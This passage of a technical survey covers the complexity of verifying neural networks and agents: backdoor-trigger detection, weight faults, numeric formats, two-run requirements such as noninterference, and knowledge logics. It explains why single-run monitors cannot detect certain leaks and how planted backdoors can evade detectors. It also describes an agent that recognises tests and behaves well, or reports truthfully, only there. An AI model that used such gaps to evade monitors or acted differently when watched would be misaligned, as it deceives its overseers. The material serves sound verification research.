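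A hidden trigger is a patch τ that puts every input in class j, so the query for detecting one has two quantifier blocks, ∃τ ∀x (c(x[τ]) = j). If pixels can take only finitely many values, Wurm proves that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The upper bound holds because one can guess the patch and then check a single "for all" requirement. For hardness, Wurm reduces from deciding whether a formula ∃u ∀v ψ(u, v) over Boolean variables is true, which is complete for the same level. The patch covers the inputs for u, and the other inputs stand for v. The score for class 1 is the number of true clauses among the m clauses of ¬ψ, and the score for class 2 is always m − ½. A patch therefore forces class 2 on every input exactly when no v makes all m clauses true, which means that ψ holds for every v.

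A backdoor scanner that makes only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier must therefore fail on some networks, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which most complexity theorists do not expect. A scanner could instead try every patch. Nine black-or-white pixels allow only 512 patches, but nine pixels with 256 brightness levels allow about 4.7 × 10²¹. If pixels can take any real value, the problem is still in the second level of the hierarchy, but whether it is complete for that level is open.

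Wurm cites two results that bear on the objection that the networks in these proofs are artificial. Mojtaba Soltanalian (2026) showed that adding small random noise to every weight does not make exact verification fast on average, unless randomised programs can solve all NP problems quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector finds. Neither result is about ordinary trained networks, for which running the verifier remains the best guide.

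### When the weights can vary

Hardware faults and imprecise chips change a network's weights. The requirement that no such change pushes the output over 1 quantifies over the weights θ. Because these weights multiply other unknown values, the formula falls outside the theory of real addition. Such problems belong with the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), the class of problems that reduce to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

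Wurm proves that finding a harmful fault is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs. The usual verification problems for such networks are in P when the weights are fixed, but when the weights can vary, the network can multiply them. If the only input is fixed at 1, an edge with weight a gives the next neuron the value a, and a second edge with weight b gives the neuron after that the value a·b. If the same stored weight b also feeds a separate output, a condition on the outputs can refer to b directly. Conditions such as a·b = 1 and a + b = c are then enough to express any problem in ∃ℝ.

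The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the hardware becomes more precise as the network grows, so that the allowed error in each weight shrinks. Wurm's proof relies on the network using some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do. The complexity is open if the network uses each weight only once, or if only one weight can be faulty.

So engineers cannot simply add the weights as variables to an existing linear encoding. They can use interval arithmetic, which computes a range for every value, but it may lose too much precision. Suppose a weight w lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and the network computes w·x − w·x with x = 1. The output is always 0, but if interval arithmetic treats the two products as independent, it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

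The table collects the results for ReLU networks.

| Quantifiers | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x | Is the output always within its bound? | coNP-complete |
| ∀x ∀x′ | Is the output independent of the secret? | coNP-complete |
| ∃τ ∀x | Is there a trigger, with finitely many pixel values? | Complete for the second level |
| ∀x ∃τ | Can a small change alter the class of every input? | In the second level, hardness open |
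| ∃θ ∃x | Can a weight fault cause a bad output? | ∃ℝ-complete |
| ∀θ ∀x | Is the output safe under every weight fault? | Complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of ∃ℝ problems |
| ∃θ ∀x | Can a change to the weights make every output safe? | In the second level if each weight has finitely many options, otherwise one alternation above ∃ℝ |

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state. The question of whether some sequence scores at least ½ ranges over sequences of every length, so no single formula of real addition with a fixed number of variables covers them all. Bollig proves that no algorithm decides this question for all recurrent networks. The proof relies on the fact that these networks can simulate probabilistic finite automata, which move at random between finitely many states. It is undecidable whether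 some input makes such an automaton finish in an accepting state with at least a given probability.

Limiting the sequence length makes the problem decidable again. For sequences of at most 20 items, we can make one copy of the network per step and treat the copies together as an ordinary ReLU network. The result does not cover violations after step 20.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, cannot be described with real addition alone, even when the input length is fixed. Their attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the input, and they use softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into positive shares that sum to 1. A formula for attention therefore needs multiplication and the exponential function. Bollig shows that first-order requirements on networks with certain smooth activation functions can express everything in that richer arithmetic. It is an open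 problem whether any algorithm can decide which statements in that arithmetic are true.

Real computers use fixed-width numbers, which restores a simple upper bound. For a fixed prompt length and number format, finding a violating prompt is in NP, because we can check any candidate by running the model on it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of length 1,000, and the bound doesn't give us a practical way to search them.

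### Handling an alternation by guessing and refuting

A verifier that accepts no quantifiers can still help with a requirement that has one alternation. Take the maximum network again, and look for an x₁ that the network returns unchanged whatever x₂ is:

∃x₁ (0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ ∀x₂ (0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 → f(x₁, x₂) = x₁)).

Vehicle would reject this formula. We can instead alternate between two kinds of query, one that guesses x₁ and one that tries to refute the guess:

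1. Guess x₁ = 0.5. The refuting query looks for an x₂ between 0 and 1 with f(0.5, x₂) ≠ 0.5, and the verifier returns x₂ = 1, where the output is 1.
2. The next guess has to work for x₂ = 1, so it must satisfy f(x₁, 1) = x₁. The only solution between 0 and 1 is x₁ = 1.
3. The refuting query now looks for an x₂ with f(1, x₂) ≠ 1. The verifier answers "unsatisfiable", so x₁ = 1 is a solution.

Every refutation adds a condition to the guessing query, and each condition needs its own copy of the network, so the query grows each round. If the guessing query becomes unsatisfiable, the original requirement is false, because any solution would have to satisfy all the conditions added so far. The final confirmation is a single query about a fixed x₁, and it doesn't depend on how we found that x₁.

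The loop may never stop. In step 1, the verifier could also have refuted 0.5 by returning x₂ = 0.75. If the next guess is 0.75, the next refutation is 0.875, and so on, the guesses approach 1 without reaching it. We can fix this by using each refutation to rule out a whole set of guesses. At x₂ = 0.75, the first neuron is off and the output equals x₂. Eliminating x₂ from the linear inequalities for this case shows that every guess x₁ < 1 can be refuted, for example by x₂ = 1, so we can rule out all of these guesses at once. A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of on and off neurons, so a loop that eliminates one combination per round must stop, although it may take exponentially many rounds.

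In a search for a hidden trigger, each guess is a patch, and an image on which the patch fails refutes it. Wurm describes existing detectors such as Neural Cleanse as searches of this kind that choose patches heuristically. A heuristic search can miss a trigger. Only an unsatisfiable guessing query or an exhaustive list of refuted patches shows that the network has none.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

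In the query at the start of this section, the word "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues introduced this type because many solvers were already doing so when queries did not specify it. If the query declares float32 instead, a solver that follows the standard must account for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

The difference shows up even in the maximum network. Over the real numbers, the output is positive whenever x₁ is positive. If x₁ = 0.000000001 and x₂ = −1, the first neuron should compute 1.000000001, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to 1. The third neuron also has the value 1, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0.

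Values can also overflow in fixed-point arithmetic, which many small devices use. An 8-bit format with 4 bits after the point covers −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. For x₁ = 7 and x₂ = −7, the first neuron should equal 14. If the device cuts this off at 7.9375, the output is 7.9375 − 7 = 0.9375 instead of 7, the larger input.

Compilers can introduce the same kind of error. In the Vehicle example, let a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 0.000000001. In 32-bit arithmetic, both a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ round to 1, so the network receives (1, 1). The compiled query requires ½(x₀ − x₁) > 0, which excludes that input. If f is positive only at (1, 1), the query is unsatisfiable even though the original formula is true. Daggitt and colleagues state that the algorithm is sound for a number type if its equation solver is sound for that type. A solver that rearranges equations as if the numbers were real is not sound for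 float32.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that deciding whether a network violates linear conditions on its inputs and outputs remains NP-complete when the verifier reasons exactly about computer arithmetic. A violating input serves as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network. The problem remains hard because networks that encode Boolean formulas need only simple weights such as 0, ½ and 1, which any reasonable number format represents exactly.

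Some specifications refer to single bits, such as "the last bit of the output is 0". If the network is already in its final number format, finding a violation is still NP-complete. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard if the format is part of the problem and its width is written as an ordinary number. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write, but a violating input then takes at least a million bits, so it is no longer a short certificate. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point formats and for floating-point formats whose exponent has a constant width. Their algorithm processes the numbers bit by bit and tracks only carries and rounding. The exact complexity for floating-point formats in general is open.

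Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language, and argue that readers of earlier work wrongly attributed it to the number format. But according to their own results, the jump requires both conditions on bits and a number format whose width can grow without limit. Checking a network in an existing 8-bit or 32-bit format is therefore still an NP problem.

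They conclude that sound tools for such networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with solvers for real numbers. This conclusion concerns complexity classes, and actual running times may differ greatly. Over the real numbers, a neuron that is always on is a linear function, which a verifier can handle with linear programming. Rounding turns it into a step function with a very large number of steps.

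Someone who has only a solver for real numbers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter requirement. If the output never exceeds 0.999 in exact arithmetic, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes it by at most 0.001, the deployed network's output never exceeds 1. This reduction is sound but not complete. The maximum network on inputs between 0 and 1 reaches the output 1 exactly, so it fails the stricter check, and only a verifier that models the rounding can determine whether the original bound holds on the device.

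## Requirements that compare a fixed number of runs

Clarkson and Schneider's hyperproperties concern a system's whole set of runs, which is usually too large to examine directly. For many hyperproperties, though, two runs are enough to show any violation. The standard example is noninterference, a computer security requirement that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that low-security users see exactly what they would see if high-security users had entered nothing. For an assistant with access to private files, this means that its replies to outsiders stay the same when we blank out the files. The original definition assumes a deterministic system. Observational determinism and generalized noninterference extend the idea to systems that make random or unspecified choices.

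### Free or busy, but not why

Strict noninterference would stop a scheduling assistant from using its user's calendar at all. In an example from Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The offer may depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why it is busy. For a run t, let req(t) be the request, free(t) the free/busy status of every slot, and offer(t) the slots that the assistant offers. The requirement is

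∀t ∀t′ (req(t) = req(t′) ∧ free(t) = free(t′) → offer(t) = offer(t′)).

The following two runs violate it:

| | Run t | Run t′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday 10:00** | Busy (confidential interview) | Busy (weekly review) |
| **Tuesday 10:00** | Free | Free |
| **Thursday 10:00** | Free | Free |
| **Offer** | Thursday | Tuesday |

Each run is acceptable on its own, since it offers a free slot and its message mentions no reason. But the request and the free/busy pattern are the same in both runs, so only the reason can explain the different offers. A colleague who notices that the assistant offers Thursday in interview weeks can infer an interview from a Thursday offer.

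Security researchers call a permitted release of this kind declassification. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a password checker, which has to reveal whether the password was correct. The paper's formula compares only runs that agree on the public input and on whether the password is correct. Every condition we add to the premise permits another release and so weakens the requirement. If the premise also required the two runs to have the same reasons, every deterministic assistant would pass, including one that writes "I can't do Monday because of the interview".

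We also have to choose what offer(t) records. If it includes the exact wording, "Tuesday works" and "How about Tuesday?" count as a violation. If it records only that the assistant offered some slot, the pair in the table passes. Response time may matter too. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that satisfies observational determinism but counts a secret number down to zero, so anyone who can time it learns the number.

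### What a monitor of single runs can detect

Suppose a monitor reads one run at a time and decides whether to flag it. A false alarm is a flag on a run of an assistant that meets the requirement. Any single run satisfies the two-run condition, because the offers are equal when t and t′ are the same run. An assistant with only one possible run therefore meets the requirement, whatever that run is.

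Flagging the run that offers Thursday would be a false alarm if the run came from an assistant that always offers the latest free slot, because that assistant meets the requirement. The same is true of every other run, because some compliant assistant could have produced it. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore flags nothing. Pandey and colleagues prove this for every requirement of this form, however the monitor makes its decisions, so using a more capable model as the monitor does not help. In their tests, nine language models approved almost all violating behaviour when they judged one action at a time, but flagged it when they saw both runs together.

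The argument assumes that the monitor has no information about the assistant beyond the run. One way around it is to accept false alarms, for example by blocking every offer the assistant makes after reading the reasons. (Tracking labels on data can also produce false alarms, and it misses cases where the secret only influences a choice.) The other is to rerun the assistant on the same request with every reason replaced by "busy" and compare the offers.

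For a deterministic assistant, one such rerun per run is enough. Two runs with the same request and free/busy pattern become identical when their reasons are blanked out. If their offers differ, at least one must differ from the offer in the blanked run, and the monitor will flag it. The monitor raises no false alarms, because a run and its blanked version violate the requirement if they lead to different offers.

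A language-model agent that samples its replies may make different offers by chance, so the monitor has to compare frequencies over many reruns. If the agent offers Thursday in 52 of 100 runs with the interview and in 48 of 100 without it, chance could explain the difference, but 90 against 10 would be strong evidence of a leak. Adding reruns can make such evidence as strong as we like, but cannot turn it into a proof.

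### k-safety and self-composition

The scheduling requirement is an example of 2-safety. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation can be shown by at most k finite runs, and neither extending those runs nor adding others can repair it. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety. If a model compares job applicants in pairs, the requirement that it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is 3-safety. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is not k-safety for any k, because enough fast runs can always bring the mean back down.

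Self-composition turns a k-safety requirement into an ordinary safety property. For the scheduling assistant, it works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the assistant, each with its own variables.
2. Let both copies take their steps at the same time. A state of the combined system is a pair (s, s′).
3. Start only from pairs with the same request and the same free/busy pattern. The reasons may differ.
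4. Call a pair bad if both copies have finished and their offers differ.
5. Ask an ordinary model checker whether the combined system can reach a bad pair.

The reduction is sound and complete, meaning that the combined system can reach a bad pair exactly when the assistant has a violating pair of runs. This holds because every run of the combined system splits into two runs of the assistant, and any two runs that meet the premise can be zipped into one run of the combined system. Koleini and colleagues zip runs step by step, so 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 become (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). For k-safety we use k copies, which is always enough because k finite runs can show any violation. When the checker finds a counterexample, unzipping it gives the runs to inspect.

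Checking several copies together takes more computation because there are more combined states. An assistant with 1,000 states has 1,000,000 pairs of states, and three copies give a billion triples. If the requirement treats the two copies alike, we need only one of (s, s′) and (s′, s), which leaves 500,500 pairs. Many of these may also be unreachable. For a ReLU network, two copies double the number of neurons, which squares the number of possible lists of on and off states, from 8 to 64 for the small maximum network.

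Sometimes we can check such a requirement without comparing every pair of runs. Suppose the request is fixed and the calendar has five slots, each free, busy with an ordinary meeting, or busy with a confidential one. There are 243 calendars and 59,049 pairs of them. If the assistant is deterministic, we can run it once on each calendar and record its offer under the calendar's free/busy pattern, of which there are 32. The requirement fails exactly when the same pattern has two different offers. If it holds, the table of offers is the rule h from the formula for non-dependence.

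### The same behaviour in test and deployment

The requirement that an agent behave in deployment as it does in testing also has a two-run version:

∀t ∀t′ (Test(t) ∧ Deploy(t′) ∧ task(t) = task(t′) → act(t) = act(t′)).

The formula is short, but engineers have to make several choices before they can check it:

- **What makes two tasks the same.** The function task should cover the user's request and what the tools returned, since an agent may rightly act differently on different search results. It should leave out cues that only give away the setting, such as placeholder names. If it covers the model's entire input, every deterministic agent passes, including one that recognises tests and behaves well only there.
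- **Which actions count.** If act records every word, a customer's real name is already a difference. If it records only which tools the agent called, an agent that sends true reports in tests and false ones in deployment will pass.
- **Which runs belong to Test and Deploy.** If no test has the same task as any deployment run, the formula is vacuously true. The earlier version, which requires a matching test run for every deployment run, fails in that case.
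- **How much random variation to allow.** For an agent that samples its replies, the formula needs a tolerance or a comparison of frequencies.

We can check the condition by self-composition, running one copy of the agent in the test setting and the other in the deployment setting. Nobody has a finite model of a large language model that is small enough to check this way, but engineers can run the agent on matched pairs of tasks. If a deterministic agent acts differently on the two tasks in a pair, it violates the requirement, but matching actions on any number of pairs don't show that it meets the requirement on untested tasks.

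### Two-run conditions on neural networks

For a classifier, a run is a single evaluation of the network, so self-composition means placing two copies of the network side by side and applying a neural network verifier to the pair.

Plain global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to get the same class, forces a network to put all inputs in one class. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this by applying the requirement only where the network is confident. With c(x) for the class of x and conf(x) for the share that softmax gives to that class, they require

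∀x ∀x′ (‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ∧ conf(x) > κ → c(x) = c(x′)).

The fairness requirement changes the premise so that x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are close in everything else. The network may still assign them different classes near a class boundary, provided its confidence there is low.

The verifier Marabou does not support softmax, so Athavale and colleagues approximate it with straight line segments and a maximum. They tested networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on four public datasets. For the German Credit data, which classifies loan applicants as good or bad risks, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. For COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants reoffend, they tested fairness with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. The verifier found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds and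 proved fairness at 0.999 in 171 minutes. The approximated confidence for this three-class network can be off by about 0.17, and the real network's confidence on the counterexample was 0.969. The network is therefore fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and the range between is undecided. The researchers point out that a network that is never confident passes trivially, so an engineer should also check how many real inputs exceed the threshold.

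Boetius and Leue build the two-run condition into the network, using two small hand-built auxiliary networks. A generator produces only pairs of inputs that satisfy the premise. A checker reads the inputs and outputs and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the conclusion holds. Suppose we want the maximum network's output never to fall when x₁ rises. The generator can take x₁, x₂ and an extra number z, and produce the inputs (min(x₁, z), x₂) and (max(x₁, z), x₂). The checker subtracts the first output from the second. For x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.6 and z = 0.8, the outputs are 0.6 and 0.8, so the checker returns 0.2. Minimum and maximum are easy to build from ReLUs, so the combination is an ordinary network, and the only thing left to verify is that its output is always at least 0. Boetius and Leue prove that this reduction is exact and also apply it to Lipschitz continuity, global robustness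 and fairness, but they report no experiments.

It is easy to leave out part of a two-run condition, as their own formula for monotonicity does. The formula requires that one output not increase when input i increases, but it lets all the other inputs differ between the two runs. If two runs have the same value for input i, the premise holds in both directions, so their outputs must be equal. Read literally, the formula accepts only networks whose output depends on no input other than i. Copying x₂ into both runs, as above, fixes this.

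*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) uses the two-copy network both to verify fairness and to train for it. It divides the possible inputs into one part for each combination of categorical values, such as occupation and marital status, and reports the percentage of parts without a counterexample. For one network on the Adult income-prediction dataset, checking only near the training examples would have found no counterexamples, but only 66% of the parts were free of them.

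Training adds a penalty based on an upper bound on how far the two copies' outputs can differ. When similar people were defined as those who differ only in the sensitive attribute, the certified share on Adult rose from 1.77% to 97.86%, and accuracy fell from 84.55% to 82.33%. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The penalty covers all pairs of inputs, including dissimilar ones, so only a network with a constant output could bring it to zero. This may be why a heavy penalty lowers accuracy. On German Credit, the strongest penalty gave 100% certified fairness but lowered accuracy to 66%, from about 74% with the weakest.

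A perfect score would not show that a network is fair in the everyday sense. A network that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies the condition automatically, but it can often infer the attribute from other inputs.

### Verifiers that track differences

Newer verifiers handle larger networks by tracking the difference between the two copies. Suppose a network computes y = 10x, and its two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.01. A verifier that bounds each copy separately finds that both outputs lie between 0 and 10, so it can conclude only that they differ by at most 10. A verifier that tracks the difference from the start finds that they differ by at most 0.1. Applying a ReLU to both copies never increases the difference between them.

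*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoSAFE, a tool built on this principle. It handles networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The researchers put the limit of the 2024 method at 15 ReLU neurons. They also weaken the requirement, after finding that the original can fail for networks that seem secure. Two nearby inputs need the same class only if the network is confident about both. A small change that turns a confident "stop sign" into a hesitant "speed limit" violates the older requirement but not the newer one. The weaker version makes sense if a person reviews all low-confidence answers, but it gives little protection if the system acts on them.

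*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds by splitting cases. If the difference between two copies of a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, the paper's straight-line approximation allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when the inputs are equal. That error disappears once the verifier treats positive and negative differences as separate cases. On 817 problems, including ACAS Xu and image classifiers, the paper's tool, SABRE, solved more problems, and faster, than methods that split on whether a single copy's neuron is on or off. SABRE is sound but not complete, because some error remains after every split.

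*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) changes the network instead. It uses networks made of logic gates, so a solver for Boolean variables can check global robustness and fairness.

### When a matching run has to exist

Exact comparison is too strict for an assistant that picks Tuesday or Thursday at random without looking at the reasons. A requirement called noninference allows this kind of randomness:

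∀t ∃t′ (blank(t′) ∧ look(t) = look(t′)).

Here blank(t′) means that all the secret inputs in t′ are blank, and look(t) is everything an outsider sees of t. For every run, there must be a run with blank secret inputs that looks the same to an outsider.

Self-composition does not work for this requirement, because every run of the first copy must have some matching partner in the second. If we require the copies to match in every run of the combined system, the harmless random assistant fails, because one copy may pick Tuesday and the other Thursday. If we require them to match in only some run, we accept an assistant that offers Thursday in interview weeks and Tuesday otherwise, because the copies agree in ordinary weeks. The requirement is not k-safety either, because no finite set of runs can refute it, since the system might also have the missing blank run.

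Inclusion between the runs of two agents has the same form. For finite models, we can decide inclusion by tracking sets of states, and the same method works here. Koleini and colleagues built a prototype for formulas with one quantifier alternation, a class that includes all the security policies they consider.

Noninference and generalized noninterference also ignore probabilities. For example, a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit satisfies generalized noninterference. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output equals the secret two times out of three, so an observer learns something about the secret.

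### Learning the matching function

Self-composition works again if a Skolem function supplies the matching run, and *HypRL* learns such a function by reinforcement learning. One of its tasks requires two robots to reach separate goals on a grid without colliding. For every run of the first robot, some run of the second must reach its own goal and avoid the first.

The method converts the formula into a score. "The robot is at its goal" becomes 1 minus the distance to the goal, and "the robots are in different cells" becomes the distance between them minus 1. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "at every step" takes the smallest score over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose the first robot reaches its goal (score 1), the robots never come closer than two cells (score 1), and the second robot gets no nearer than three cells to its goal (score −2). The overall score is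 −2, and the second robot can raise it by moving closer to its goal. Both robots learn from this score. The second robot's policy also receives the first robot's run so far but, like the player in the games described earlier, not the first robot's future moves.

The table gives average results on four maps after 1,000 training episodes. A shield is a separate program that blocks unsafe actions.

| Map | Ordinary learning: steps | Collisions | With shield: steps | Collisions | *HypRL*: steps | Collisions |
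|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 0.19 | 17.4 | 0 | 7.58 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 | 0.28 | 75.2 | 0 | 11.90 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 | 0.01 | 11.50 | 0 | 12.48 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 0.2 | 33.46 | 0 | 23.20 | 0 |

*HypRL* needed the fewest steps on three maps. On ISR and Pentagon, however, its robots still collided, at least as often as with ordinary learning, though the differences are within the margin of error. Only the shield prevented collisions on every map.

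In another task, a medic must rescue victims but may enter a burning cell only after a firefighter has put out the fire. On a 3 × 3 grid, the medic trained with *HypRL* took 144 steps on average to finish, compared with 787 for one trained with hand-written rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid, the *HypRL* medic took about 8,000 steps, and the other did not finish within 10,000. The agents in these experiments share all their observations, and the method does not yet cover agents that each see only part of the environment.

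The learned policies still need a separate check, but it is simpler than the original problem because both policies are now fixed and no matching run has to be found. Two robots on a 10 × 10 grid have 10,000 pairs of positions. If each policy depends only on the current positions, a model checker can check whether any pair the robots can reach puts them in the same cell. The engineers have to supply a model of how the robots move for this check, which the training did not need.

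## Requirements about knowledge, sets of runs and strategies

Self-composition works when a fixed number of runs is enough to show any violation. Some requirements on groups of agents have no such number, because they concern what each agent knows about what the others know. Other requirements quantify over strategies, which are functions from what an agent has seen to what it does next.

### What two robots know

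Suppose two robots with learned policies carry a heavy beam. An operator radios a stop signal to robot 1, which passes it on to robot 2. Robot 2 confirms to robot 1, and robot 1 confirms the confirmation. If any of these four messages is lost, the exchange ends. This gives five possible runs, r₀ to r₄, where exactly n messages arrive in run rₙ.

| Run | Messages robot 1 received | Messages robot 2 received | Runs that look the same to robot 1 | Runs that look the same to robot 2 |
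|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | 0 | 0 | r₀ | r₀, r₁ |
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | r₁, r₂ | r₀, r₁ |
| r₂ | 1 | 1 | r₁, r₂ | r₂, r₃ |
| r₃ | 2 | 1 | r₃, r₄ | r₂, r₃ |
| r₄ | 2 | 2 | r₃, r₄ | r₄ |

A robot knows that the signal arrived if it arrived in every run that looks the same to that robot. In r₁, robot 1 knows this but robot 2 does not, because r₀ looks the same to robot 2. In r₂, r₃ and r₄ both know. HyperLTL can express the requirement that both robots know whenever both halt:

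∀t ∀t′ (halt(t) ∧ (t ~₁ t′ ∨ t ~₂ t′) → arrived(t′)).

Here t ~₁ t′ abbreviates G (see₁(t) = see₁(t′)), which means that at each step, robot 1 sees the same thing in both runs. Both quantifiers are "for all", so self-composition can check the formula.

"Knows" here refers to the information a robot has, so a robot whose policy ignores its radio knows just as much as one whose policy obeys it. The network still affects which runs look the same. A recurrent network can use everything the robot has received so far, but if a feed-forward network takes only the current step as input, more runs look the same and the robot knows less.

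The formula also compares whole runs, but a robot has to decide partway through one. At step 3, two runs need to look the same only over their first three steps. Beutner and colleagues report that HyperLTL needs an extension, such as operators that refer to earlier steps, to express knowledge at a given step.

### Common knowledge

Suppose each robot halts once it has received a message. Both then halt in r₂, r₃ and r₄, and the formula holds. But in r₁ only robot 1 halts, and the beam falls. No other policy fixes this. If the robots always halt together, and they halt in r₂, then robot 1 also halts in r₁, because it receives the same information in both runs. Robot 2 must then halt in r₁ too, and therefore also in r₀, where no signal arrived.

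To halt together, and only after a signal, the robots need common knowledge of the signal. Each level of knowing what the other knows needs one more run variable. "Robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows" already compares t with a t′ and that t′ with a t″. A HyperLTL formula has a fixed number of variables, so it cannot cover every level. In Hyper²LTL, the logic with set variables that Beutner and colleagues introduced, the requirement is:

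∀t (halt(t) → ∃X (X(t) ∧ ∀t′ ∀t″ (X(t′) ∧ (t′ ~₁ t″ ∨ t′ ~₂ t″) → X(t″)) ∧ ∀t′ (X(t′) → arrived(t′)))).

When t = r₂, the set X must contain r₂, so it must also contain r₁, which looks the same as r₂ to robot 1, and r₃, which looks the same as r₂ to robot 2. Because X contains r₁, it must also contain r₀, and because it contains r₃, it must also contain r₄. The signal did not arrive in r₀, so no suitable X exists and the requirement fails.

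More confirmations would only lengthen the chain. A wired stop line that both robots read at the same moment would break it, because both robots could then tell every run with a signal from every run without one.

### What each logic costs

Frenkel and colleagues collect the computational complexity of checking a finite-state model against a formula in each logic. The fixpoint fragment in the table is the part of Hyper²LTL in which each set variable stands for the smallest set that a rule for adding runs produces.

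| Logic | Cost of checking a model | What this means for a user |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | Every check ends in principle. Long formulas cause most of the difficulty. |
| HyperLTL | Tower-complete | Every check ends in principle, but each quantifier alternation can add another exponential to the running time. |
| Fixpoint fragment of Hyper²LTL | As hard as truth in second-order arithmetic | No tool can settle every case, and a check may run forever. |
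| Full Hyper²LTL | As hard as truth in third-order arithmetic | No tool can settle every case, and some answers depend on unsettled questions of set theory. |

Tower-complete problems, like deciding formulas of monadic second-order logic, are non-elementary, but formulas with few quantifier alternations are often manageable. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025) mention an analysis of a hardware bus controller and another that detects software written to cheat in emission tests, in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder*.

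Second-order arithmetic consists of statements that quantify over natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Deciding which of them are true is much harder than deciding whether a program halts. If a program halts, we can confirm it by running the program. But for the fixpoint fragment, no procedure can confirm every "yes" answer or every "no" answer.

Third-order arithmetic adds quantifiers over sets of sets of numbers, which is enough to state the continuum hypothesis. There is therefore a finite model and a Hyper²LTL formula such that the model satisfies the formula if and only if the hypothesis is true. Such a formula is unlikely to come up in practice, but it shows why nobody can build a complete checker for the full logic.

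*The Complexity of Fragments of Second-Order HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2025) proves that the problem stays as hard as deciding truth in third-order arithmetic even if every set must be a smallest set with some property, or every set must be a largest one. The problem becomes easier only when a step-by-step rule builds the set.

### Approximating the set from below and above

Common knowledge belongs to the fixpoint fragment. If the signal arrived in every run of some closed set containing t, then it also arrived in every run of the smallest closed set containing t, which is a subset of the first. So we can start with {t} and repeatedly add every run that looks the same to some robot as a run already in the set, without searching through all possible sets.

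This process may never finish when there are infinitely many runs. Beutner and colleagues therefore compute two approximations of X:

- The lower approximation is what the process has produced after some number of rounds. All its runs certainly belong to X.
- The upper approximation is any set that contains t and to which the rule adds nothing new. It certainly contains all of X.

To prove that every run in X is good, we check that every run in the upper approximation is good. To refute the claim, we need only one bad run in the lower approximation. If neither works, the algorithm computes more rounds or looks for a tighter upper approximation. In the robot example, two rounds from r₂ reach r₀, which refutes the requirement.

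Upper approximations matter when the rounds never end. Suppose a run contains one event, and the rule lets the event swap places with an empty neighbouring step. Each round moves the event one step further, so no finite number of rounds produces all the resulting runs. But the set of runs with at most one event contains the original run, and swapping never leads out of it. This set therefore contains X, so no run in X has two events.

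The tool HySO implements the method and finds upper approximations by automata learning, in which a program proposes a small automaton, tests whether the rule adds anything to the set the automaton describes, and corrects the automaton if so. HySO settled two properties of the swapping kind, one in about one second and the other in about two. On a chain of confusable runs between two agents, similar to the robots' chain, it needed 2n − 1 rounds for a chain of length n, which took 3.8 seconds for n = 10 and 103 seconds for n = 100.

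HySO can also compare runs that differ only in timing. Observational determinism rejects a program whose outputs agree but appear a few steps apart. If we let X contain all versions of a run with some steps repeated, we can check whether two runs agree once such repetition is allowed. One test program failed the strict check and passed the one that allows repeated steps, and each check took less than a second. The models are small and HySO is a prototype, so these times don't show how long it would take to check a system with millions of states.

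### Finite models and logs

Because a log of test runs is finite, every question in the table is decidable for it. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde, 2026) studies models with no loops except at final states, which repeat forever. Runs in a tree-shaped model share only their beginnings, while runs in an acyclic model can also merge again after splitting. The complexity results below are for a fixed formula and a growing model.

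| | Tree-shaped model | Acyclic model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixpoint fragment** | P-complete | EXP-complete (exponential time) |
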